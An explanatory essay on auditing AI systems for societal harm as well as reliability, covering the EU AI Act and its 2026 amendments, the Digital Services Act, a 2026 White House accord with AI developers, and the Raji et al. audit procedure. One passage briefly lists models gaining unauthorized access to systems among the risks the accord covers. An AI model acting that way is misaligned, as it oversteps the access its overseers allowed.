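# Auditing AI systems for societal harm as well as technical reliability

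## What an AI audit is, and what reliability testing leaves out

An AI audit is a documented examination of an AI system, and of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard. The system might be a model that a city uses to pick benefit claims for fraud checks, a social media platform's ranking algorithm, or a general-purpose model behind a chatbot. The standard might be a statute, an industry norm or a company's own published principles. The auditor collects evidence, compares it with the standard and reports a conclusion.

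*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the young practice of AI auditing to finance, safety engineering and social science. Financial auditing took its modern form after 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety audits go back to nineteenth-century factories, where unions wanted a way to hold employers to account for injuries. Social scientists use the word "audit" for a type of field experiment. In a well-known one, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious CVs, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. AI auditors likewise check records, inspect how an organisation controls its risks, and feed a system paired inputs to see whether it treats people differently. The European Union Agency for Railways' definition of an audit also requires that auditors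 not be responsible for what they examine, a condition that carries over to AI.

### How an audit differs from a benchmark, a test and an impact assessment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Testing a system means running it and comparing its behaviour with a requirement. An impact assessment is an attempt, usually made before a system goes into use, to work out whom it will affect and how.

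A benchmark would rank the city's fraud model against its rivals on a set of old claims. A test might confirm that the model catches known frauds at the promised rate. An impact assessment would cover what happens to a family whose payments stop during an investigation. An auditor can use all of these as evidence, but also has to look at how the city bought the model, who approved it, and whether the statements made about it are true.

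*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. The kind of audit it proposes includes both. It also warns against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor would make this error by treating a good benchmark score for the city's model as proof that the city's fraud programme is sound.

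### Internal and third-party audits

An organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, while an independent outside body carries out a third-party audit. Choosing between them largely means weighing the greater access of internal auditors against the greater credibility of outside ones.

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, made the case for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Employees can see training data and intermediate versions of a model, and they can intervene before launch. At the time, outsiders could often only query the finished product, after it had already affected people. However, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the public does not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

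Brundage and colleagues want to avoid the trade-off between independence and access by giving outside auditors deep, secure access to confidential material, much as accountants have. Their proposal covers only the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose models (developers), not those that use AI systems in their own work, such as cities, banks or employers (deployers). Even with independence and access, an audit's findings would expire under the proposal once their assumptions stopped holding, because a change to the model or to how people use it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

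### Reliability, and the power plant that pollutes

Much of engineers' testing before and after launch concerns technical reliability, which is how consistently a system performs its specified function. Measures include accuracy, robustness and uptime. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define reliability with respect to a stated period and stated operating conditions. They point out that average benchmark accuracy measures capability and does not establish reliability in this sense.

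*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making purchases. The parts are consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) and limits on how bad a failure can be.

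Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score shows how narrow their idea of reliability is. For each task, the score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the score is deliberately designed to measure repeatability separately from success. A system that wrongs the same people in the same way every day would therefore also score highly. Rabanser and colleagues say explicitly that they leave out value alignment and other broad socio-technical questions, and that by "safety" they mean only that failures have bounded operational severity.

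Raji and colleagues used a power plant in 2020 to illustrate what reliability testing leaves out. The plant can produce electricity steadily while its pollution damages the surroundings. Similarly, an AI system can pass every quality check and still fall short of its makers' stated ethical expectations. Raji and colleagues connect this distinction to work on "urgent governance" in environmental studies. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose work they cite, makes the same point about a chemical plant in a column for Communications of the ACM. She adds that a gun is as reliable when fired in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, though much more dangerous.

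Raji and colleagues conclude from this that ethical evaluation needs a separate governance structure. It can sit inside the existing quality-assurance workflow, but its goal centres on social benefit rather than accuracy or profit. They set out a five-stage audit procedure to put this into practice, and support it by arguing from other industries and working through two invented client projects. These show why an organisation might want the separation, but not that it works.

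### Why better engineering does not close the gap

Reliability testing can cover a societal harm if the specification rules it out. If a plant's specification includes an emissions limit, a plant that exceeds the limit has failed. Reliability engineers are moving this way. Pan and colleagues want definitions of failure to include privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as well as wrong outputs. This helps with any harm that someone has foreseen, can measure and is willing to write down, but many harms do not meet those conditions.

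The specification itself may be harmful. Leveson writes that of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years, none involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Her experience is mostly with physical systems such as aircraft, but the same reasoning applies to other software, because a test can only show that software meets its requirements.

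In Britain, after the BBC uncovered cheating on English tests that foreign students took for their visas, the testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else in their place. The company classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate the results, began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that far more effort went into finding cheats than into protecting the falsely accused. A better voice model would have made fewer mistakes, but it would not have settled how much risk the government may place on honest students to catch dishonest ones.

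Another question is who can challenge a system's decisions. Idaho built a formula to set how much Medicaid assistance people with developmental disabilities could receive. When some recipients reported drastic cuts, the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, tried to find out how the state had calculated the amounts and was told the method was a trade secret. It took a class action to force disclosure, and it emerged that the builders had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors. The staff who reviewed appeals had felt unable to question the formula's result.

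The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, describes three obstacles to challenging a harmful AI system. The first is a "knowledge gap", where people do not know that a system has harmed them or cannot prove it. The second is a "threshold problem", where each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The third is an "egocentrism problem", where people consent to a practice for their own convenience and so weaken the position of anyone who wants to contest it on their behalf. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system is harmless, and a deployer who relies on complaint counts may badly underestimate the damage.

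Even an accurate system can harm many people when it is used at scale. With a false positive rate of 1%, a system that screens a million honest claimants wrongly flags 10,000 of them. The harm is worse when many decision-makers rely on the same few products. Raji and colleagues quote an estimate that nine out of ten American landlords use automated tenant-screening reports. If one landlord misreads a record, the applicant loses one flat, but an error in a widely sold report can lead many landlords to reject the same applicant. One such error, a false arrest record, kept a man and his nine-year-old daughter in a motel room for nearly a year.

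### Individual, collective and societal harm

Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts AI harms by whose interest it is.

- **Individual harm** falls on an identifiable person. Police in the United States wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match.
- **Collective harm** is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. If a facial recognition system misidentifies people of colour more often than others, everyone of colour who passes its cameras bears a higher risk.
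- **Societal harm** is damage to an interest shared by society, such as equality, democracy or the rule of law, beyond the losses of identifiable individuals. If officials approve decisions from a system that they cannot assess, nobody can properly answer for whether those decisions are lawful. That matters to people who will never deal with the system, just as the integrity of the courts matters to people who never enter one.

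The same system can cause all three. A biased facial recognition system wrongs the person it misidentifies and the group it is biased against, and it damages everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

Societal harm is the hardest of the three to audit. It tends to appear late, after many organisations have done similar things, and often no single organisation caused it. It also has no obvious unit of measurement. Smuha concedes the difficulty but thinks it is manageable, citing indices that break the rule of law into elements people can assess separately.

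Auditors of the most capable models have so far defined societal harm narrowly. Brundage and colleagues include "emergent social phenomena" among the four risks that audits of these models should cover, giving as examples addiction to AI, AI-induced psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm. By Smuha's definitions, these are mainly individual and collective harms. An audit could cover them thoroughly and still reveal little about effects on elections or equality before the law.

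### What a fundamental right adds

Fundamental rights are legally protected rights such as non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and a fair hearing. The EU lists its own in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. These rights add to the idea of harm a legal claim that holds even if an AI system benefits people on average.

Suppose the city's fraud model saves enough money to raise payments to 50,000 households, but also cuts off 200 honest claimants without explanation or a hearing. An analyst who adds up the gains and losses may well find that claimants as a whole are better off. The 200 still have a claim against the city, and the city cannot answer it by pointing to the average. Smuha counts the breach of a right as a harm in itself, so the claim does not depend on how much money each of them lost.

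Aggregate benefit still matters. The Charter permits a limit on a right only if the limit is provided for by law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim. The city can therefore cite the savings in its defence, but they are not a sufficient defence on their own.

Rights are also limited because they mostly belong to individuals, who must usually bring legal challenges themselves. No one in particular holds a right to a healthy democracy. Smuha therefore looks to EU environmental law as a model for legal remedies, since it lets members of the public challenge certain decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. An auditor's list of affected rights will overlap with a list of societal harms, but each will include items missing from the other.

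### The objection that many harms are plain malfunctions

The Idaho formula was built on bad data. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Both systems look like faulty products, which raises the question of why an audit should separate reliability from harm.

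*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* offers the best evidence for this objection. From a database of more than 800 AI controversies, Raji and colleagues selected 283 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They argue that critics of AI too often assume the products work. If a product does not work, there is no need to weigh its harms against its benefits, and ordinary consumer-protection and product law may already apply. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) extends the argument to US policy on "Impossible AI", its term for systems claimed to do something no system could do, such as detect criminality from a face.

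The objection is right about cases like Michigan and Idaho, where an auditor who began with a long debate about values would waste time. But we can't conclude from the 283 cases that most harms are malfunctions, because they were selected as examples of failure.

The objection breaks down when a system does its job well. Imagine facial recognition that correctly identifies every marcher at a protest. It has no errors to fix, and each improvement in accuracy makes it a better tool for frightening people away from the next march. (Smuha's example of political manipulation, the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica, is shakier ground, since Raji and colleagues cite reporting that its personality scores were barely better than chance.)

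It also depends on a broad definition of malfunction. Raji and colleagues classify the lack of a working appeals process as a missing safety feature. That is reasonable only once someone has decided that benefits claimants are entitled to an appeal, and testing the system against its original specification could not have produced that decision. Raji and colleagues recognize the danger of defining malfunction too broadly. They decline to define functionality as meeting stakeholders' expectations in general, because that would bring in wider ethical concerns.

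Their dismissal of worries about highly capable AI as premature has not held up, and as systems improve, more of the harm will come from systems that work as intended. But systems still malfunction. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. So it makes sense for an auditor to check first that a system does what its developer claims, since a failure there can settle the matter with little effort. If the system passes, someone still has to examine whom it harms and which rights it affects, and the engineers who ran the tests may lack both the knowledge and the authority to do that.

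## Dividing the work among developers, deployers, auditors and regulators

Someone must be responsible for looking for harm and have enough access to do it. The EU's AI Act gives most of this responsibility to developers, who check their own high-risk systems before sale. The EU's Digital Services Act gives it to large online platforms, which must pay outside auditors to check their work. In the United States, six AI companies have promised the White House to hire auditors, but the promise leaves much of the auditors' job undefined.

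### The AI Act: most developers check themselves

The AI Act can class a system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first category covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the product already needs an outside check before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. The rules for these systems do not apply yet. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 moved the starting date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

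Once the rules apply, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the steps. The developer identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates how serious they are in the intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It also assesses any risks that come to light after launch. It should design risks out where it can, add controls where it can't, and give deployers the information they need. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", initially by the developer.

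This duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design and development, or by providing technical information. The developer of a city's fraud model would have to deal with skewed training data. But if the city decided to stop payments before anyone looked at a flagged claim, the developer could do little beyond warning against it in the instructions. The developer must also test that the system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Since the developer defines that purpose, this is mostly a reliability test. The rules on data go further and require the developer to look for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

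It is unclear how far the Act covers societal harm. Its opening article lists democracy and the rule of law alongside Charter rights as things to protect, but its article on risk management lists only health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that the opening article extends risk management to democracy and the rule of law, but neither article has instructions for developers on how to assess harm to them.

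A developer can also decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk and, for example, perform only a narrow procedural task, improve work that a human has already finished, or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The developer must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but does not need approval. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, which should exclude most tools that score individuals from it.

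Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and benefits, the developer does this itself by comparing its quality management and technical documentation with the Act. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Developers of biometric systems such as facial recognition, however, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law, or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do this. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, so a notified body that examines a medical device also examines its AI.

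As a result, outside checks before sale focus mainly on products that could injure someone. A benefits model or a hiring tool, whose main danger is to people's rights, can reach the market after only an internal audit. One reason to accept this is that few organisations know how to assess effects on rights. But this arrangement relies heavily on oversight after the sale.

### What deployers and regulators have to do

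The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's part in it.

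Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. They are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a hiring tool does not need a FRIA, but it may still need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

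A deployer also legally becomes a developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. A company whose recruiters paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a ranking could therefore have a developer's duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

Each country has one or more market surveillance authorities, which can demand documentation, investigate systems and order changes. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, can obtain the documents they need for their work from those that developers and deployers keep under the Act. If the documents do not show whether a system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

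For most companies that breach their duties for high-risk AI systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines do not compensate the people harmed. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover death, injury, property damage and data loss caused by software, but not discrimination. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and would normally sue the employer rather than the developer.

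### What the 2026 amendments changed

The July 2026 amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, are known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The legislators gave their reasons in the preamble, which an independent website reproduces as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. They wrote that delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also maintained that the changes would not reduce the level of protection.

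European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, disagreed. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), its joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, called the agreed text a rollback of safeguards before they had even started to apply and urged the European Parliament to reject it.

Their main dispute is about the delay. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. A system put on the market before its deadline may be exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. EDRi points out that this gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later deadline lets more systems qualify.

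The legislators had a practical problem because a facial recognition developer can't assess itself against standards that don't exist, and its government may not yet have approved any notified body to do the assessment instead. EDRi says the EU should have provided guidance, money and compliance tools. That may have been good advice in 2024, but it would not have produced the missing standards by August 2026. Still, a delay can hardly leave protection unchanged, because someone whom a hiring tool rejects in the spring of 2027 will have fewer safeguards than under the original timetable.

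EDRi has the stronger argument about the public database. The Commission had proposed that developers who exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules should no longer have to register them. Parliament and the member states kept registration but shortened the public entry, which no longer has to include the developer's reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. The legislators said they wanted to streamline compliance and reduce costs, but developers must write down their reasons anyway, so publishing them would cost very little. Without those reasons, a journalist or researcher has no easy way to spot a doubtful exemption.

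The amendments also made rights bodies more dependent on other regulators, because these bodies now obtain documents under Article 77 through the market surveillance authority instead of directly from the company. The Commission had presented this as a clarification that would strengthen cooperation between authorities. A single contact point could help a small equality body that doesn't know which company holds a file. EDRi expects delay and friction, especially where the system belongs to the police or migration authorities. Rights bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so the damage will vary from country to country.

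The amendments also make it easier to look for discrimination. Testing whether a system treats ethnic minorities worse usually requires data on people's ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. *The 47 recitals* note that bias can also come from what deployers do and from systems outside the high-risk category, and the amendments extend the exception to both where strictly necessary. EDRi worries that this will make it normal to feed sensitive data into AI systems, and that replacing names with codes will not stop people from being re-identified. Those are real risks, but a deployer that isn't allowed to use ethnicity data can't audit itself for ethnic discrimination.

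AI in machinery has moved from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's machinery rules, to encourage innovation. EDRi objects that those rules deal with product safety and were not written to address bias or the monitoring of workers. FRIAs remain, but deployers may now refer to a data protection assessment for parts of them. EDRi fears this will become a shortcut. Developers and deployers must now "support" their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. But the regulation also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

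### Platforms assess, auditors check, the Commission supervises

The Digital Services Act is an EU law on online services that already applies. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law names four groups:

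- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising contribute to each risk, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. These duties clearly cover societal harm, but it is less certain that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do.

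The division of labour is also simpler for a platform, which both builds and runs its ranking algorithm and so holds the code and the records of what people saw and did. It can't blame a customer for misusing the algorithm or claim that it has no data on use.

Each year the platform must pay for an independent audit and give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its obligations and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and say what it has done instead. It later publishes the risk assessment and the audit report, and may remove confidential material from them. The Commission supervises all of this and can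 impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

An auditor of this kind mostly checks whether the platform's own assessment of its risks is complete and well supported. The auditor can conclude that the platform assessed the risk to elections diligently, but the auditor does not have to measure the effect on any election to do so. Outside researchers vetted by a national regulator provide another check, because they can request platform data to study systemic risks.

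### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the two-page document. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three.

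The accord itself had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
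| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The order is odd because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards an audit needs. The standards are also internal, so six auditors might apply six different sets.

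It isn't clear what the auditors will examine, either. Mascellino says they will assess whether a company's controls are working. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), says they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The White House's December statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These are different jobs. An auditor could inspect a company's controls in a few weeks using documents and interviews, but would have to test a model to find out whether it works as its designers intended. Monitoring would continue with no set end date.

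On any of these readings, most societal harm appears to be out of scope. Mascellino lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unauthorized access to systems as risks. A biological attack would harm society, but the list includes nothing about discrimination, elections or access to public services. An auditor who asked only whether a model works as designed would again be assessing technical reliability and missing what it leaves out.

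The same companies have wider obligations in Europe. Under a separate part of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The European Commission supervises these developers through its AI Office. The accord adds a commitment to hire an outside auditor, but for a narrower set of dangers.

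Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in demand for accredited auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had backed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that outside evaluators be independent and disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline.

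The accord also sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The accord also places no duties on deployers, such as hospitals or banks that use the models.

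The accord does have the advantage of speed. If the companies keep to their dates, they will have auditors and board reviews about four months after signing, while the AI Act's rules for Annex III systems will apply more than three years after the Act came into force. The accord may also lead to firmer rules, since its text allows that the measures might one day become law. For now, a company could hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow brief and still meet the December deadline.

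### Who does the work in practice

The best evidence on who assesses harm concerns general-purpose models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. They scored each report on each subject, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without much explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

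Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of that gap comes from how the team collected its material. It scored developers' release reports on all seven subjects, including those the reports didn't mention, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will almost certainly say something detailed about bias. The comparison is good evidence that third parties describe their evaluations more fully than developers do, but not that they cover the full set of subjects three times as well.

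The developers' own scores were low in absolute terms. Among the larger companies, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, so even the highest average was not far above the score for a vague mention. Only 8% of release reports included anything about data and moderation labour.

Reuel and colleagues also report a decline over time, which is clearest for environmental costs. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, based on only four models, to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, based on 11. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. The average across all seven subjects has been less steady. It fell from 0.69 in early 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, when the bias score was the highest since early 2023. A single rise or fall may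 reflect which companies released models that quarter.

To find out why reporting was thin, the team interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid the topic of the environment because it has become "a touchy subject". Several said that sensitive content gets more attention because an offensive output embarrasses the company. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern of scores. Developers used to publish environmental figures regularly, so a lack of know-how can't explain why they stopped.

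Third parties can fill only some of the gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but outsiders can't find out how much the company paid its content moderators, or how much electricity it used in training, unless the company discloses it. Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal even the zip code of a data centre, which makes it hard to estimate the impact of its power use. Outside researchers also concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, so a less famous model may get no scrutiny.

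The scores measure how much an organisation reported, so an organisation can score well by describing a bad test in detail. Reuel and colleagues also limited the study to models before deployment. They left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because those depend on how people use a model. The study therefore can't show how many cities or employers examine how their systems affect people.

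### How a hiring tool slips through

Suppose a developer sells a supermarket chain a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The developer tested the tool on 2,000 old applications, half from women and half from men, and recommends that recruiters read every application that scores 60 or more. In the test, 500 women and 500 men reached that score, so the tool seemed to treat them equally.

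The chain receives far more applications than its recruiters can read, so it raises the cut-off to 85 without changing the model. In the developer's test data, 100 men and 60 women scored that high. If the chain's applicants are similar, a woman is now 60% as likely as a man to have a recruiter read her application.

The developer doesn't know about the new cut-off and has no record of the chain's applicants or hires. It did have the figures for a cut-off of 85, and could have published results for a range of cut-offs with a warning about high ones. Busy employers can be expected to raise the cut-off, so a high cut-off is arguably a foreseeable risk that technical information would reduce, and addressing it is therefore part of the developer's job under the AI Act. But the developer also decides, in its own conformity assessment, whether it has done that job.

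If the chain counts the women it interviews, it can see that it is interviewing fewer of them, but it can't see why, because the model is a trade secret and the recruiters' screen shows only a score. Managers might therefore assume that fewer qualified women applied. As a private employer, the chain doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which might have led it to look for the cause. It could check for differences between women and men with data it probably already holds. To check for differences by ethnicity or disability, it would need sensitive data, which the 2026 amendments allow it to use for this purpose under strict conditions.

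Now suppose the developer hires an auditor to test the model for sex bias at the recommended cut-off, using the developer's data. The auditor correctly reports no difference. Desai warns that customers can mistake such a narrow finding for a broader endorsement, and the chain's purchasing department could easily do so. A conscientious auditor would state in the report that it had not examined other cut-offs or any employer's actual use. Even that auditor would have needed the chain's permission to examine how the chain used the model.

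The market surveillance authority could demand documents from both companies and combine them, but it needs a reason to investigate. The developer assessed itself, so no notified body has seen its documentation. An equality body might ask questions if applicants complained. But a woman who receives a standard rejection cannot know that a man with a similar application got through, which is the "knowledge gap" that Smuha describes.

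The two companies could close most of this gap with a better contract. The developer would supply results by group for every cut-off the software allows. The chain would record the cut-off it uses and send the developer figures on who gets through, and the contract would let the auditor examine both the model and the chain's settings. The AI Act partly supports this arrangement by requiring developers to monitor their systems after sale and deployers to pass on relevant information, but it leaves much of what that includes to the two companies. The chain should settle these terms before it buys the tool, while it can still choose another supplier.

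## Planning which harms to examine and by what standard

The auditor who tested the supermarket's hiring tool at its recommended cut-off answered the question correctly, but the question was too narrow. That kind of mistake happens before testing starts, when someone decides which harms to look for and what result counts as a failure.

### Five stages, and who writes what

In their 2020 paper on internal audits, Raji and colleagues divide an audit into scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is a document from the development or audit of a system. Each stage produces artifacts so that people can later reconstruct who decided what.

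| Stage | What happens | Main documents and who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors clarify the system's purpose and look for likely harms, with little use of the system itself | Product team: product requirements and a statement of the principles the product must meet. Auditors: ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | Auditors: map of the people involved, interview notes, first failure analysis, drawing on what the product team knows |
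| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the development records exist | Auditors: checklist. Product team: model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed | Auditors: test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles, and the organisation decides what to fix | Auditors: final risk analysis, summary report. Auditors and engineers together: plan for fixing problems |

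A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet documents a dataset in a similar way, including how the data was collected.

During scoping, auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which largely determine what the rest of the audit covers. For the ethical review, a board asks who is likely to be affected and how. Raji and colleagues want the board to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, because developers often can't see their own assumptions. The researchers also suggest asking reviewers for a first judgement and then whether they might come to regret it. In the social impact assessment, the auditors consider how the system might change people's health, property, communities, political systems and surroundings, and how serious each change would be in the setting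 where the system is used.

In the interviews during mapping, auditors look for choices that may be sensible on their own but harmful in combination, such as one engineer's dataset and another's cut-off. They also listen for whatever the team's metrics leave out. If records are missing, auditors can write them or require the product team to do so. A datasheet written the week before the audit is weaker evidence than one written during the original work, so the report should give its date.

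Raji and colleagues' procedure starts after someone has decided to hold an audit, and it doesn't specify which systems should get one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing one use at a time, starting with the highest-stakes uses. This makes particular sense for language models, since a hospital and a marketing department may use the same model with very different consequences.

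### A screening tool and a photo booth

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy whose principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants a tool for screening reports of child abuse, and the other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a smile detector that triggers the camera in its photo booths.

During mapping, the auditors find that the booth could do more harm than leaving a customer unhappy, which at first seemed the worst outcome. Its design excludes people who don't smile for photographs. They may be autistic, come from a culture with more formal portraits, or just want a serious picture. The model card lists a possible misuse, which is treating a smile as proof that someone is happy. The datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. Privacy is also in scope because the booth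 handles images of faces, which are biometric data.

Raji and colleagues think the project could still go ahead if the consultancy trained the model on more varied faces, left the smile trigger off until a customer chose it, and explained how the booth stores images.

Applying the same five principles to the screening tool leads to a much larger audit. A false alarm can separate a family that could have recovered, and too many false alarms overwhelm the staff. A missed case can leave a child injured or dead. The auditors have to test whether the model has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty, examine how it handles children's records, and study how its output fits into the wider child protection system. Raji and colleagues say the consultancy may have to stall or cancel the project, partly because its team may be unable to make the necessary fixes.

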